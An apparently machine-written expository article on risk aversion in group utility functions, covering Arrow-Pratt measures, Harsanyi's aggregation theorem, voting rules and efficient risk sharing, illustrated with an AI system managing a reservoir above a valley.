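# Risk aversion in group utility functions and how AI systems should weigh catastrophic outcomes

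## Risk aversion, group utility and catastrophic outcomes

Risk aversion is the preference for a sure outcome over a gamble with the same average result. Economists describe it with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person's choices among gambles maximise the expected value of those numbers. A decision that affects many people calls for a group utility function, which combines their individual functions to rank gambles for all of them together. The group function's degree of risk aversion can differ from every member's. The strength of this risk aversion, and how it changes as people become worse off, affect how much a rare disaster should count against a likely benefit.

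The question arises for any AI system that chooses on behalf of many people. Suppose such a system manages the reservoirs above a valley with a million residents, each of whom has wealth of €100,000. It can keep the present water level, which leaves everyone's wealth unchanged, or raise the level to generate more electricity. Raising it brings each resident €1,000 with probability 0.999, but with probability 0.001 a dam fails and each resident loses €90,000. The expected gain is €909 per person. Some residents would take that gamble and others would refuse it, but the system has to choose one water level for all of them.

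*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) places cases like this in social choice, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. It also argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for aligning frontier models with people's preferences, largely sidesteps this problem.

### Measuring one person's risk aversion

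According to expected utility theory, a person should multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results and pick the gamble with the highest total. The utilities come from the person's choices. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) illustrate this by assigning 1 to your favourite fruit and 0 to your least favourite. Suppose you can have either a strawberry for sure or a gamble that gives you your favourite fruit with some probability and your least favourite otherwise. The utility of the strawberry is the probability at which you would be indifferent between the two. The theory rests on four axioms: preferences must cover every pair of gambles, be transitive and contain no jumps, and mixing the same third gamble into two others must not reverse their order.

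The endpoints of the scale are arbitrary, because multiplying all of a person's utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change any of that person's choices. This is a problem only when utilities are combined for a group.

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure outcome that a person finds equally good. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, the amount the person would give up to avoid the uncertainty. A risk-averse person has a positive risk premium. Under expected utility, a person is risk-averse exactly when their utility function is concave, so that each extra euro adds less utility than the one before. Daniel Bernoulli proposed such a function in 1738 to explain why nobody pays much for a coin-tossing game with infinite expected winnings. Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013) calculate in *Risk and Choice* that someone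 with logarithmic utility and a wealth of 10 would pay at most 2.88 to play.

John Pratt in 1964 and Kenneth Arrow in 1965 independently arrived at the usual measure of how concave a utility function is. Toda (2017), in *Risk Aversion*, derives it in a few lines. Take a person with wealth w who faces a small gamble ε with mean zero, and let a be the most they would pay to avoid it. Then

u(w − a) = E[u(w + ε)].

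For small stakes the left side is close to u(w) − a·u′(w), and the right side is close to u(w) + ½·u″(w)·Var(ε), because the term in u′ vanishes when the gamble has mean zero. Solving for a gives

a ≈ ½ · R(w) · Var(ε), where R(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x).

R = −u″/u′ is the Arrow-Pratt measure of absolute risk aversion. The premium for a small risk is half of R times the variance. The formula divides by u′ because u″ alone changes with the arbitrary unit of the utility scale. The reciprocal of R, 1/R, is called risk tolerance.

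Pratt also proved that if one person's R is at least as high as another's at every level of wealth, that person demands at least as large a premium for gambles of any size. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* sets out this result in full. The condition "at every level" matters for catastrophes because a disaster moves people to levels of wealth far from those at which anyone has observed their choices.

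### Constant and decreasing risk aversion

Economists mostly use a few families of utility function, which differ in how R changes with wealth. A coin toss to win or lose €10,000 illustrates the differences.

Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) means that R is the same at every level of wealth. The utility function is exponential, u(x) = −e^(−αx), and R(x) = α. If α is 0.00002 per euro, a person would give up €993 to avoid the toss, whether they own €20,000 or €100,000. The small-risk formula gives €1,000. For normally distributed gambles, the certainty equivalent is exactly the mean minus half of α times the variance, which explains much of the family's popularity.

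Under decreasing absolute risk aversion (DARA), R falls as people become richer (R′(x) < 0). One example is u(x) = ln x, for which R(x) = 1/x. Someone with this function would pay €501 to avoid the toss at a wealth of €100,000, and €2,679 at €20,000. Arrow thought DARA was the realistic case because it makes people put more money into risky assets as they grow richer. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk* shows that a CARA investor puts the same amount into risky assets at any wealth.

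Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) holds x·R(x) fixed at some number γ, so R(x) = γ/x. The utility function is u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ln x when γ is 1. Every risk-averse CRRA function is also DARA, because R(x) falls as wealth rises, but attitudes to risks stated as a share of wealth do not change with wealth. With γ at 2, a person would pay 1% of their wealth to avoid a coin toss that would win or lose them 10% of it. That is €1,000 for someone with €100,000 and €200 for someone with €20,000.

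In the reservoir example, suppose two residents have €100,000 each. One has the CARA function with α = 0.00002 and the other has the CRRA function with γ = 2. At their present wealth they have the same R, and they would pay nearly the same to avoid the coin toss (€993 and €1,000). Yet the CARA resident values the higher water level at a sure gain of €742, while the CRRA resident values it at only €89. They differ because a dam failure would leave each with €10,000, and at that wealth R is still 0.00002 for the CARA resident but ten times as high for the CRRA resident. The small-risk formula misses this and puts the premium at about €80 for both, when it is actually €167 for the CARA resident and €820 for the CRRA resident. Evidence on how people handle everyday risks can therefore be of very little use for predicting their attitude to a catastrophe.

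### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the standard argument for how to combine such functions. His aggregation theorem has three premises. Each member's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility. So does the group's ranking. And the two are linked by the ex ante Pareto principle: if every member prefers one gamble to another, the group should prefer it too. ("Ex ante" means before anyone knows how the gamble turns out.) The full version adds that the group is indifferent when every member is, and that one member's preference decides the matter when nobody else minds. The conclusion, in the form that Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state it, is that for every gamble p

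W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

where W is the group utility function, the U's are the members' utility functions and the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a pair of coin tosses to explain why premises that don't involve addition still force a sum. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In the first toss, Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry on heads, and both get coconuts on tails. In the second, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry on tails. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so by ex ante Pareto the tosses are equally good for the group. The group maximises expected utility, and its scale is set so that both getting coconuts has a value of zero. Half the value of "apple and strawberry" must therefore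 equal half the value of "apple and coconut" plus half the value of "coconut and strawberry", which makes the value of the joint outcome a sum with one term per person. When only Ann's fruit varies, the group has to follow her preferences, so her term is a constant times her own utility. The same is true of Bob's term.

According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which is critical of the idea, Critch and Russell (2017) and Demski (2018) use the theorem to argue that an AI system serving many people should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem also holds approximately. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) proves that if a group's ranking violates the Pareto principle by no more than ε on its utility scale, its utility function lies within ε/2 of some weighted sum.

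Disagreement about probabilities is a more serious problem for the theorem, which assumes that all the residents put the chance of a dam failure at one in a thousand. Mongin and Pivato show that when two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, but agree on the ranking of at least one pair of gambles, no group ranking can satisfy both the Pareto principle and expected utility.

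Even with shared probabilities, the theorem does not fix the weights. They need not be equal, and they change whenever someone rescales a member's utility function, even though rescaling doesn't affect the member's choices. It is also disputed whether the utilities measure well-being at all. The choice of weights can decide the reservoir case. Suppose one resident is risk-neutral, another has γ = 3, and the utilities are scaled so that one more euro at present wealth counts the same for both. Raising the water level then scores +909 for the risk-neutral resident and −3,966 for the cautious one. The sum is negative, which counts against raising the level.

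Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, propose a different scale. They add axioms that require impartiality and limit which alternatives may influence the ranking, and derive a sum in which each person's worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. On that scale the neutral resident's expected utility rises by 0.0100 and the cautious resident's falls by 0.0008, so the sum favours the higher level. This reverses the decision reached on the previous scale, although neither resident's preferences have changed.

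Peitler and Schlag have one version that scales utilities over the available options and another that scales them over every possible alternative. Under the second, adding a disaster even worse than the dam failure stretches the cautious resident's scale far more than the neutral one's, which reduces the cautious resident's influence on the decision about the dam. This is a problem for anyone who hopes aggregation alone will protect the people who fear catastrophe most.

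### Three meanings of "weighing catastrophes more heavily"

People who want an AI system to weigh catastrophes more heavily can mean quite different things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

The weakest requirement is that the system count every person's loss. A dam failure would cost the valley €90 billion, so at a probability of 0.001 the expected loss is €90 million. A system that served only the person who gave it instructions, or that rounded small probabilities down to zero, would leave out most or all of this loss. Counting it in full adds no tail weight, if tail weight means how much a rare, very bad outcome counts compared with its probability times the plain sum of the losses. The expected gains of €999 million also belong in the sum, so a plain sum of euros favours raising the water.

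When each person's utility function is concave, a loss of €90,000 counts for more than ninety times as much as a gain of €1,000, and this extra weight carries over to the sum of everyone's utilities. The table gives the results for a valley where everyone has the same CRRA function. Since the gain is 999 times as likely as the loss, the higher water level has lower expected utility once the loss counts for more than 999 times as much as the gain.

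| γ | Loss of €90,000 relative to gain of €1,000, in utility | Certainty equivalent of raising the level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk neutral) | 90 times | gain of €909 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 231 times | gain of €767 |
| 2 | 909 times | gain of €89 |
| 3 | about 5,000 times | loss of €3,744 |

The decision flips just above γ = 2, which is uncomfortably close to the middle of what economists believe. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) gathers 1,021 estimates of γ from 92 studies and, after correcting for publication bias, puts the mean at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. Toda guesses that most people fall between 2 and 5. At γ = 2, a person would accept an even chance of losing 10% of lifetime income or gaining 12.5%; at γ = 5, the gain would have to be about 20%.

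A stronger demand is to give catastrophes more weight than they get in the expected sum of utilities. Some safety engineers already do this. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* describes limits of the form C/n^α on the probability that an accident kills more than n people. With α = 1 the limit is risk neutral: when n rises tenfold, the permitted probability falls tenfold. With α = 2 it falls a hundredfold. The stated motive is public aversion to large death tolls. A society may regard an explosion that kills 1,000 people as worse than 1,000 traffic accidents that kill one person each.

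No choice of weights or curvature in Harsanyi's formula can by itself make a single catastrophe worse than separate accidents that impose the same risk on each person. Suppose 1,000 people each face a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, either from separate accidents or from a single explosion that would kill them all. If people care only about their own fate, everyone is indifferent between the two cases, and by the ex ante Pareto principle the group must be indifferent too. More concave utility functions make each death count for more, but equally so in both cases. To rank the explosion as worse, a planner must reject one of Harsanyi's premises or identify a further harm that only the explosion causes, such as the loss of a whole town.

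## When everyone faces the same outcome

In the reservoir example, every resident gains €1,000 if the dam holds and loses €90,000 if it fails. If the residents cannot insure one another, they face a common outcome, meaning one that every member experiences alike and cannot trade away. Groups that can divide their gains and losses behave differently. Let x be each resident's change in wealth. Harsanyi's theorem gives the group the utility function U(x) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(x), where the weights wᵢ are positive and do not depend on x.

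### The group's risk aversion as an average

To find the group's risk aversion, differentiate the sum twice. U′ is Σ wᵢuᵢ′, and U″ is Σ wᵢuᵢ″, which equals −Σ wᵢuᵢ′Rᵢ because Rᵢ = −uᵢ″/uᵢ′. Dividing one by the other gives

R(x) = Σ pᵢ(x)·Rᵢ(x), where pᵢ(x) = wᵢuᵢ′(x) / Σ wⱼuⱼ′(x).

*Generalised Means of Simple Utility Functions with Risk Aversion* (Conniffe, 2007) derives this formula to find more flexible utility functions for individuals, but the algebra is the same for a group. If everyone became one euro richer, the weighted sum of utilities would rise, and pᵢ is member i's share of that rise. The shares add up to one, so the group's R always lies between the lowest and highest R among its members, which means that adding utilities cannot make a group more cautious about small risks than its most cautious member.

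The weights wᵢ are fixed, but the shares pᵢ change with x. A very risk-averse person's marginal utility climbs steeply as things get worse, and that person's share climbs with it. Differentiating the share gives pᵢ′ = pᵢ(R − Rᵢ), so a member with above-average risk aversion gains share as x falls and loses it as x rises. The slope of the group's risk aversion follows from the product rule:

R′(x) = Σ pᵢRᵢ′ + Σ pᵢ(R − Rᵢ)Rᵢ = Σ pᵢRᵢ′ − Σ pᵢ(Rᵢ − R)².

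The first term is the average of the members' own slopes. The second subtracts the weighted variance of their coefficients, which is zero when all members have the same R and positive otherwise. Disagreement about risk therefore lowers the slope, whatever the members' utility functions are.

### Pratt's theorem on sums

If all members have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with the same coefficient, both terms are zero and the group has CARA too. If their coefficients differ, the variance is positive, so the group has strictly decreasing absolute risk aversion (DARA) even though no member does. If all members have DARA, neither term can be positive and the group has DARA.

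Pratt proved this last result in the 1964 article that introduced the measure R. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2016), in *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience*, identify it as Theorem 5 of that article and adapt it to discounting, replacing marginal utility with a person's discount function and R with their rate of time preference (the proportional rate at which the discount function falls). They also give the exact condition for a strict decrease. For risk, the condition is that the group's R falls strictly unless all members have the same constant R on some interval of x. Conniffe describes Pratt's version as a result about two utilities, but adding one member at a time extends it to any number.

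The derivation above uses second derivatives, which the theorem doesn't need. Nielsen (1997), in *Monotone Risk Aversion*, shows that a risk-averse utility function has DARA exactly when −ln u′ is concave, or in other words when u′ is log-convex. A positive function f is log-convex if its value between two points never exceeds the weighted geometric mean of its values at those points:

f(λx + (1−λ)y) ≤ f(x)^λ · f(y)^(1−λ).

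Anchugina and colleagues prove that the sum of two log-convex functions is log-convex. They add the inequalities that define log-convexity for each function, then use the fact that a geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic mean. The group's marginal utility is a weighted sum of the members' marginal utilities, so it is log-convex whenever theirs are.

A sum of utility functions with increasing risk aversion need not have increasing risk aversion itself, because the variance term can outweigh the increases in the members' own risk aversion. Conniffe shows that a weighted sum of constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) functions with different values of γ isn't CRRA either, since its relative risk aversion falls as wealth rises.

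A group of CARA members can therefore accept a gamble at one starting level of x and refuse it at another, even though no member's choice depends on the starting level. For example, suppose two people have coefficients 1 and 3, and their weighted marginal utilities are equal at x = 0. A gamble adds 1 to x with probability 0.8 and subtracts 1 otherwise. The first person always accepts it and the second always refuses, but the group accepts only when x starts above 0.92.

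Anchugina and colleagues repeat an example by Jackson and Yariv that has the same structure. Constantine multiplies utility by 0.5 for each day of delay, and Patience multiplies it by 0.8. If their household can have 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow, the discounted totals are 20 and 19.5, so it chooses the 10. If both options are moved a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so the household prefers to wait, even though neither person's ranking has changed.

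### The most risk-averse member in a disaster

For the pair with coefficients 1 and 3, the weighted marginal utilities are e^(−x) and e^(−3x), and the formula becomes

R(x) = (e^(−x) + 3e^(−3x)) / (e^(−x) + e^(−3x)).

| Outcome x | Share of the member with coefficient 3 | Group R(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1.24 |
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 |
| −1 | 88% | 2.76 |
| −2 | 98% | 2.96 |

The group behaves almost like its less risk-averse member when outcomes are good and almost like its more risk-averse member when they are bad. More generally, as x falls, the ratio of member j's share to member k's grows at the proportional rate Rⱼ − Rₖ. In a group of CARA members, the most risk-averse member's share therefore approaches 100% as x falls without limit, for any positive weights.

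This result has a counterpart in the economics of discounting. Weitzman showed, as Anchugina and colleagues report, that when someone is unsure which constant discount rate applies, the effective rate for the very distant future is the lowest of the possible rates. Discount functions with higher rates shrink towards zero faster, so they eventually contribute almost nothing to the average. Similarly, the cautious members of the group lose influence as x rises and dominate as x falls.

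The shift also affects large gambles that start from a moderate outcome. At x = 0 the pair's R is 2, halfway between the two members' values. A single person with a constant coefficient of 2 would accept a sure loss of 0.66 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 1, but the group would accept 0.72. The two members individually would accept 0.43 and 0.77. The group accepts more than the single person because the losing side of the gamble counts for more in its decision, and the cautious member has most of the influence there.

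In the valley, the size of the effect depends heavily on the shape of the utility functions. Suppose half the residents have a CARA coefficient of 0.00001 per euro and the other half have 0.00003, with equal marginal utilities at present wealth. A loss of €90,000 raises the more cautious half's share from 50% to 86%. If the two halves instead have CRRA functions with γ = 1 and γ = 3, the same loss raises that share to 99%.

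Suppose instead that a single cautious resident lives among a million bolder ones. With the same two CARA coefficients, that resident's share would reach 50% only after everyone had lost about €690,000, nearly seven times what anyone owns. With the CRRA functions, it would reach 50% once everyone's wealth had fallen to about €100. The limit result holds in both cases, but a real group may never get near the limit.

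A large group's risk aversion can depend heavily on its few most cautious members. Suppose the residents' CARA coefficients follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.00002, again with equal marginal utilities at present wealth. The group's marginal utility is then proportional to 1/(50,000 + x), so its utility function is ln(50,000 + x), although every member's is exponential. (Anchugina and colleagues cite a parallel result by Sozou, who derived hyperbolic discounting from exponentially distributed hazard rates.) The group's R grows without bound as the loss approaches €50,000, so the group would refuse any gamble that carries some chance of a loss that large. In a finite group, R can't exceed the most cautious member's coefficient, but that coefficient can be very high.

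### How scaling moves the takeover point

All these examples assume equal marginal utilities at one particular outcome. The members' choices don't justify that assumption, because the unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary. In the two-person case, multiplying the cautious member's utility by a positive number k moves the point where the two shares are equal from x = 0 to x = ½ ln k. Dividing that member's utility by 100 moves the point to x = −2.3, which lowers the group's R from 2.76 to 1.14 at x = −1 and from 2.96 to 1.71 at x = −2.

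Rescaling shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape or its limits of 1 and 3. The most risk-averse member's preferences dominate in a sufficiently bad disaster on any scale, but the scale determines how bad it has to be. If two members have risk-aversion coefficients α and β, rescaling by a factor of k moves this threshold by ln k/(β − α), so the choice of scale matters most when their attitudes to risk are close.

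Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, treat the choice of scale as an ethical judgement. Like Peitler and Schlag, they scale each person's utilities from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). They then add an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's premises, which together imply equal weights. The axiom says that if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength on this scale and everyone else is indifferent, the group should be indifferent too. They do not claim that this is the only way to measure strength of preference.

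Under zero-to-one scaling, the takeover point depends on the worst outcome under consideration. If x can range from −2 to 2, the member with coefficient 3 overtakes the member with coefficient 1 at x = −1.46. If x can fall to −4, this happens only at −3.45. Over any wide range, the takeover point lies about 0.55 above the worst outcome. This is why considering a worse disaster weakens the cautious member's influence, as in the reservoir case.

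In *Fair Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) raise a related objection to zero-to-one scaling. The point at which a more risk-averse person gains priority over a less risk-averse one depends on the exact shapes of both curves, so risk aversion has no systematic effect on priority. They propose giving everyone's utility function the same level and slope at the poverty line. More risk-averse people then get more priority below the line and less above it. In the two-person example, this amounts to putting the poverty line at x = 0. The advantage is that priority switches at an outcome with a recognisable meaning, although someone still has to decide where the poverty line is.

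With this scaling, making one member more risk-averse can make the group less risk-averse at good outcomes. If the second member's coefficient rises from 3 to 4, the group's R rises from 2.76 to 3.86 at x = −1, but falls from 1.24 to 1.14 at x = 1 because the member's share there drops from 12% to 5%. Similarly, Jouini, Napp and Nocetti (2013) find in *Collective risk aversion* that when two people share risks efficiently, an increase in one person's risk tolerance can raise the group's tolerance at some levels of total wealth and lower it at others.

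### Unanimity and polyarchy

Rules other than a weighted sum can take the group's risk aversion outside the range of its members'. Conniffe studies a family of them, the generalised means

U = (Σ wᵢuᵢ^(−λ))^(−1/λ).

Setting λ = −1 gives the weighted sum, λ = 0 the geometric mean and λ = 1 the harmonic mean. As λ grows, the formula approaches the smallest of the members' utilities. For any λ above −1, the group's R is an average of the members' coefficients plus extra caution from the rule itself, a term that is positive unless uᵢ′/uᵢ is the same for everyone. Unlike a sum, the formula also requires positive utilities, so it depends on where each person's scale has its zero.

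Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, arrive at minimum and maximum rules by studying how organisations approve projects. Each member judges a project with outcome x and approves it if u(x) plus a random error is positive. With the error distribution they use, the probability of approval is 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Under unanimity a project needs everyone's approval, so with two members A and B the group's probability is the product of theirs. Csaszar and Eklund then ask what utility function would lead one person to approve projects equally often. The answer for unanimity is

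u(x) = −ln(e^(−u_A) + e^(−u_B) + e^(−u_A−u_B)).

This function stays within 1.1 of the smallest of u_A, u_B and u_A + u_B. Under polyarchy, where one member's approval is enough, the corresponding function stays within 1.1 of the largest of the three. The random error also sets the scale of each member's utility, because a member who judges projects more consistently has a steeper function.

Their main example has two risk-neutral members with utilities 5 + x and −5 + 3x. The group faces an even chance of winning or losing 10. This bet is as bad as a sure loss of 2.5 under the unanimity function and as good as a sure gain of 4.4 under the polyarchy function. To accept a bet with these stakes, the group would need a 73% chance of winning under unanimity but only 11% under polyarchy. Any weighted sum of the two utilities is a straight line, which makes the even bet worth exactly zero.

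The unanimity function conflicts with the ex ante Pareto principle. A group that maximised the function's expected value would accept a sure loss of 2 to escape the bet, although both members would rather take the bet than lose 2. The conflict arises because Csaszar and Eklund derive the function from votes on projects with known outcomes and then average it over the outcomes of the bet. If the two members voted on the bet itself, each would value it at its mean of zero, so the group would approve it as often as a project with a certain outcome of zero, and the extra caution would disappear. The effect of unanimity on a group's risk aversion can therefore depend on whether members vote before or after they know the outcome.

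Csaszar and Eklund also combine two CARA members, one with a coefficient of 0.1 and a utility of 10(1 − e^(−x/10)), the other with a coefficient of 0.2 and a utility of 10(1 − e^(−x/5)). The table shows each rule's result for an even chance of winning or losing 5, averaging over the outcomes as Csaszar and Eklund do.

| Who or what evaluates the bet | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| Member with coefficient 0.1 | −1.20 |
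| Member with coefficient 0.2 | −2.17 |
| Sum of the two utilities | −1.90 |
| Unanimity function | −2.62 |
| Polyarchy function | +0.39 |

The sum is more cautious than one member and less cautious than the other, unanimity is more cautious than both, and polyarchy produces a taste for risk that neither member has. But in a disaster, the group's R is no higher under unanimity than under the sum. When both utilities are well below zero, their sum is lower than either, so the unanimity function follows the sum. Unanimity's extra caution comes from a bend around x = 0, where the function is about three times as steep below the bend as above it.

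This bend gets sharper as the group grows. If all N members have the utility function u(x) = x, the unanimity function is close to x for large gains and to Nx for large losses. To accept a bet that would win or lose the same large amount, a group of three would need about a 75% chance of winning, and a group of ten would need about 91%. A weighted sum of the same utilities is risk-neutral for a group of any size.

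Csaszar and Eklund suggest that the same method could describe groups that include an AI system. The system could act as a gatekeeper, whose approval every project needs, or as a spotter, which can approve projects alone. A spotter's attitude to losses would matter a great deal, because when every member's utility is negative, the polyarchy function follows the one closest to zero. A system that assigned disasters a less negative utility than its human colleagues did would therefore set the whole group's attitude to them.

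## When gains and losses can be shared

If a flood destroys one street, other residents of the valley can compensate the people who lived there. The outcome for the group then depends on the total gain or loss and how the residents divide it. Risk sharing is efficient when no other division would make one member better off without making another worse off. A group that shares risk efficiently is less risk-averse towards the total than any of its members would be if they bore it alone.

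Borch studied such arrangements between insurers in 1962, and Wilson extended the theory in 1968 to syndicates, groups that take a risk together and split the proceeds. Eliashberg and Winkler (1981), in *Risk Sharing and Group Decision Making*, separate the group's external problem of choosing a gamble from its internal problem of dividing the result. They assume that everyone agrees on the probabilities. For each possible total y, the group chooses the amount xᵢ that each member i receives to maximise Σ wᵢuᵢ(xᵢ) subject to Σ xᵢ = y. The maximum, U(y), is the group's utility for the total y. It is still Harsanyi's weighted sum, but the group now also chooses how to divide the total.

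### Why risk tolerances add

In the best division, moving a euro from one member to another can't raise the weighted sum. Every member's weighted marginal utility must therefore be the same, and it equals the value to the group of one more euro:

wᵢuᵢ′(xᵢ) = U′(y) for every i.

Differentiating with respect to y gives wᵢuᵢ″(xᵢ)·xᵢ′(y) = U″(y), where xᵢ′(y) is the part of an extra euro that goes to member i. Dividing this equation by the previous one and changing the signs gives

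Rᵢ(xᵢ)·xᵢ′(y) = R(y), or xᵢ′(y) = R(y)/Rᵢ(xᵢ).

The parts of the extra euro add up to one, so R(y)·Σ 1/Rᵢ(xᵢ) = 1, and therefore

1/R(y) = Σ 1/Rᵢ(xᵢ).

The group's risk tolerance is the sum of its members' risk tolerances. Members share any group gain or loss in proportion to their own tolerances, so they all gain or lose together.

It follows, as Eliashberg and Winkler show, that the R of a group of n people lies between the lowest and the highest of the members' coefficients divided by n. A large group is therefore almost risk-neutral about a risk of fixed size. Suppose a resident with a CARA coefficient of 0.00003 faces an even chance of losing €90,000. Alone, this person would pay about €24,000 more than the expected loss to be rid of the risk. If a million residents share it, half with that coefficient and half with 0.00001, the whole valley would pay only 1.5 cents more than the expected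 loss. (This does not carry over to a loss that hits everyone at once, because the total loss then grows with the group.)

### Two members with exponential utility

Eliashberg and Winkler work through the case of two CARA members with coefficients c₁ and c₂. The best division is

x₁ = c₂/(c₁ + c₂)·y + s and x₂ = c₁/(c₁ + c₂)·y − s,

where s is a side payment that does not depend on y. Substituting these amounts into the weighted sum gives an exponential group utility function with coefficient c₁c₂/(c₁ + c₂).

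If two members have risk-aversion coefficients of 1 and 3, the group's coefficient is 0.75, lower than either member's. The bolder member takes three quarters of every gain and loss, and the cautious member takes the rest. Suppose the group is offered an even chance of winning 2 or losing 0.7. Taken alone, this bet would be as bad as a sure loss of 0.07 for the bolder member and 0.47 for the cautious one. If they split it three to one, it is worth 0.044 to the bolder member and 0.015 to the cautious one, so both accept.

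In this example, the members' certainty equivalents add up to the group's, which is 0.059. Adding certainty equivalents can also be used as a rule for aggregating preferences. Chambers and Echenique (2012), in *When does aggregation reduce risk aversion?*, look for rules that make a risk-sharing household less risk-averse than each of its members while satisfying the Pareto principle and an invariance axiom. The sum of certainty equivalents is the only one of these rules that never ranks a mixture of two sure divisions below both.

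The weights affect only the side payment, which is

s = ln(w₁c₁/w₂c₂)/(c₁ + c₂).

If the utilities are 1 − e^(−x) and 1 − e^(−3x) and have equal weights, the bolder member pays the cautious one 0.27 whatever the total is. Multiplying one member's utility by 100 would change this payment but leave the group's coefficient at 0.75. The choice of scale strongly affected the group's attitude to a common outcome, but here it affects only how the total is divided.

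Sharing also stops the cautious member from dominating the group's risk aversion in a disaster. When the same two people had to bear the same outcome, the group's R rose from 2 towards 3 as things got worse. With sharing, R is 0.75 for the total, which becomes 1.5 when expressed per person for comparison, and it stays constant at every level of y. Under efficient sharing, the bolder member absorbs most of the loss, which keeps the two weighted marginal utilities equal.

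Eliashberg and Winkler's model also allows members to care about one another's payoffs. The group's utility for Ann's payoff is then a weighted sum of everyone's utilities for it, and the group's risk aversion towards her payoff is an average of theirs, just as for a common outcome. The tolerances for different people's payoffs add up only after this averaging. The group therefore has DARA if several CARA members disagree about the risks Ann should bear. This additive model does not account for how evenly payoffs are distributed, so Eliashberg and Winkler also develop a multilinear version.

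### What the group inherits

Write T for risk tolerance. Differentiating the sum of tolerances gives

T′(y) = Σ xᵢ′(y)·Tᵢ′(xᵢ).

The parts xᵢ′ are positive and add up to one, so the slope of the group's tolerance is an average of the members' slopes, weighted by xᵢ′. Hara, Huang and Kuzmics (2007), in *Representative consumer's risk aversion and efficient risk-sharing rules*, use this formula, which they credit to Wilson, to show that the group has DARA if every member does. The same is true of CARA, even when the members' coefficients differ, because an average of zeros is zero. It is also true of increasing absolute risk aversion. When members differed but faced a common outcome, only DARA was sure to carry over to the group.

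Differences between members still have an effect, but it appears one derivative later. Hara and colleagues prove that

T″(y) = Σ (xᵢ′)²·Tᵢ″ + (1/T)·Σ xᵢ′·(Tᵢ′ − T′)².

The last sum is the variance of the members' slopes. As the total grows, the members whose tolerance rises fastest take a growing share of each extra euro, so the group's tolerance rises at an increasing rate. If every member's tolerance is a straight line but the slopes differ, the group's tolerance curves upwards, and the group has a type of utility function that none of its members has.

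### Different degrees of relative risk aversion

A CRRA member has a tolerance of xᵢ/γᵢ. Multiplying the group's R by y gives its relative risk aversion:

y·R(y) = 1 / Σ (xᵢ/y)(1/γᵢ).

This is a harmonic mean of the members' γ's, weighted by their shares of the total, and these shares change with y. The table shows two members with γ = 1 and γ = 3, whose weighted marginal utilities are equal when each has €100,000.

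| Total | Bolder member (γ = 1) | Cautious member (γ = 3) | Group's relative risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000,000 | €800,000 | €200,000 | 1.15 |
| €200,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 | 1.50 |
| €62,500 | €12,500 | €50,000 | 2.14 |
| €20,000 | €717 | €19,283 | 2.80 |

Hara and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. When members have different values of γ, the group's relative risk aversion falls strictly as the total rises, from near the most risk-averse member's value when the total is close to zero to near the least risk-averse member's value when it is very large. In an earlier version of the work, *Representative Consumer's Risk Aversion and Efficient Risk-Sharing Rules* (2002), Hara and Kuzmics object on these grounds to models that treat a whole economy as one person with a constant γ. A constant γ may be a reasonable assumption for each individual, but any difference in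 γ between individuals makes it false for the group.

For this pair, sharing barely changes the group's attitude to a disaster. If both had to bear the same 90% loss, the group's relative risk aversion would be 2.98 instead of 2.80. Sharing makes far more difference when the very cautious are a small minority. Hara and colleagues cite an experimental study in which 5% of people had a γ of 33 or more, the median was around 7, and 5% had 1.3 or less. As a crude version of this, suppose 5% of the valley has γ = 33, 90% has γ = 7 and 5% has γ = 1.3, again with equal weighted marginal utilities at present wealth.

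| | Present wealth | After a 90% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone bears the same loss | 8.0 | 33.0 |
| Residents share the loss efficiently | 5.9 | 9.1 |

The most cautious 5% determine the valley's attitude to a disaster that they can't escape. If the others can insure them, the cautious 5% keep 58% of their wealth, which is 29% of what the valley has left, and their preferences count for much less. The theorem about totals close to zero also holds here, but a 90% loss is far too small to bring the group's risk aversion to 33.

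This insurance creates extreme inequality. After the same loss, the boldest 5% would have about 11 cents each. Whether such a division is acceptable depends on the weights, which efficiency does not determine. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that scaling each person's utility from 0 to 1 can give one person nearly everything and leave the others in deep poverty, even when there is enough to keep everyone above the poverty line. They propose scaling utilities so that everyone's utility function has the same slope at the poverty line. Everyone then stays above the line whenever the total allows it, and nobody is above it when the total doesn't.

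### Groups that behave like one person

The weights did not affect the group's decisions in the exponential example because both members' tolerances had the same slope, zero. A utility function has hyperbolic absolute risk aversion (HARA) when its tolerance is a straight line, T(x) = a + bx. CARA is the case b = 0, and CRRA is the case a = 0 with b = 1/γ.

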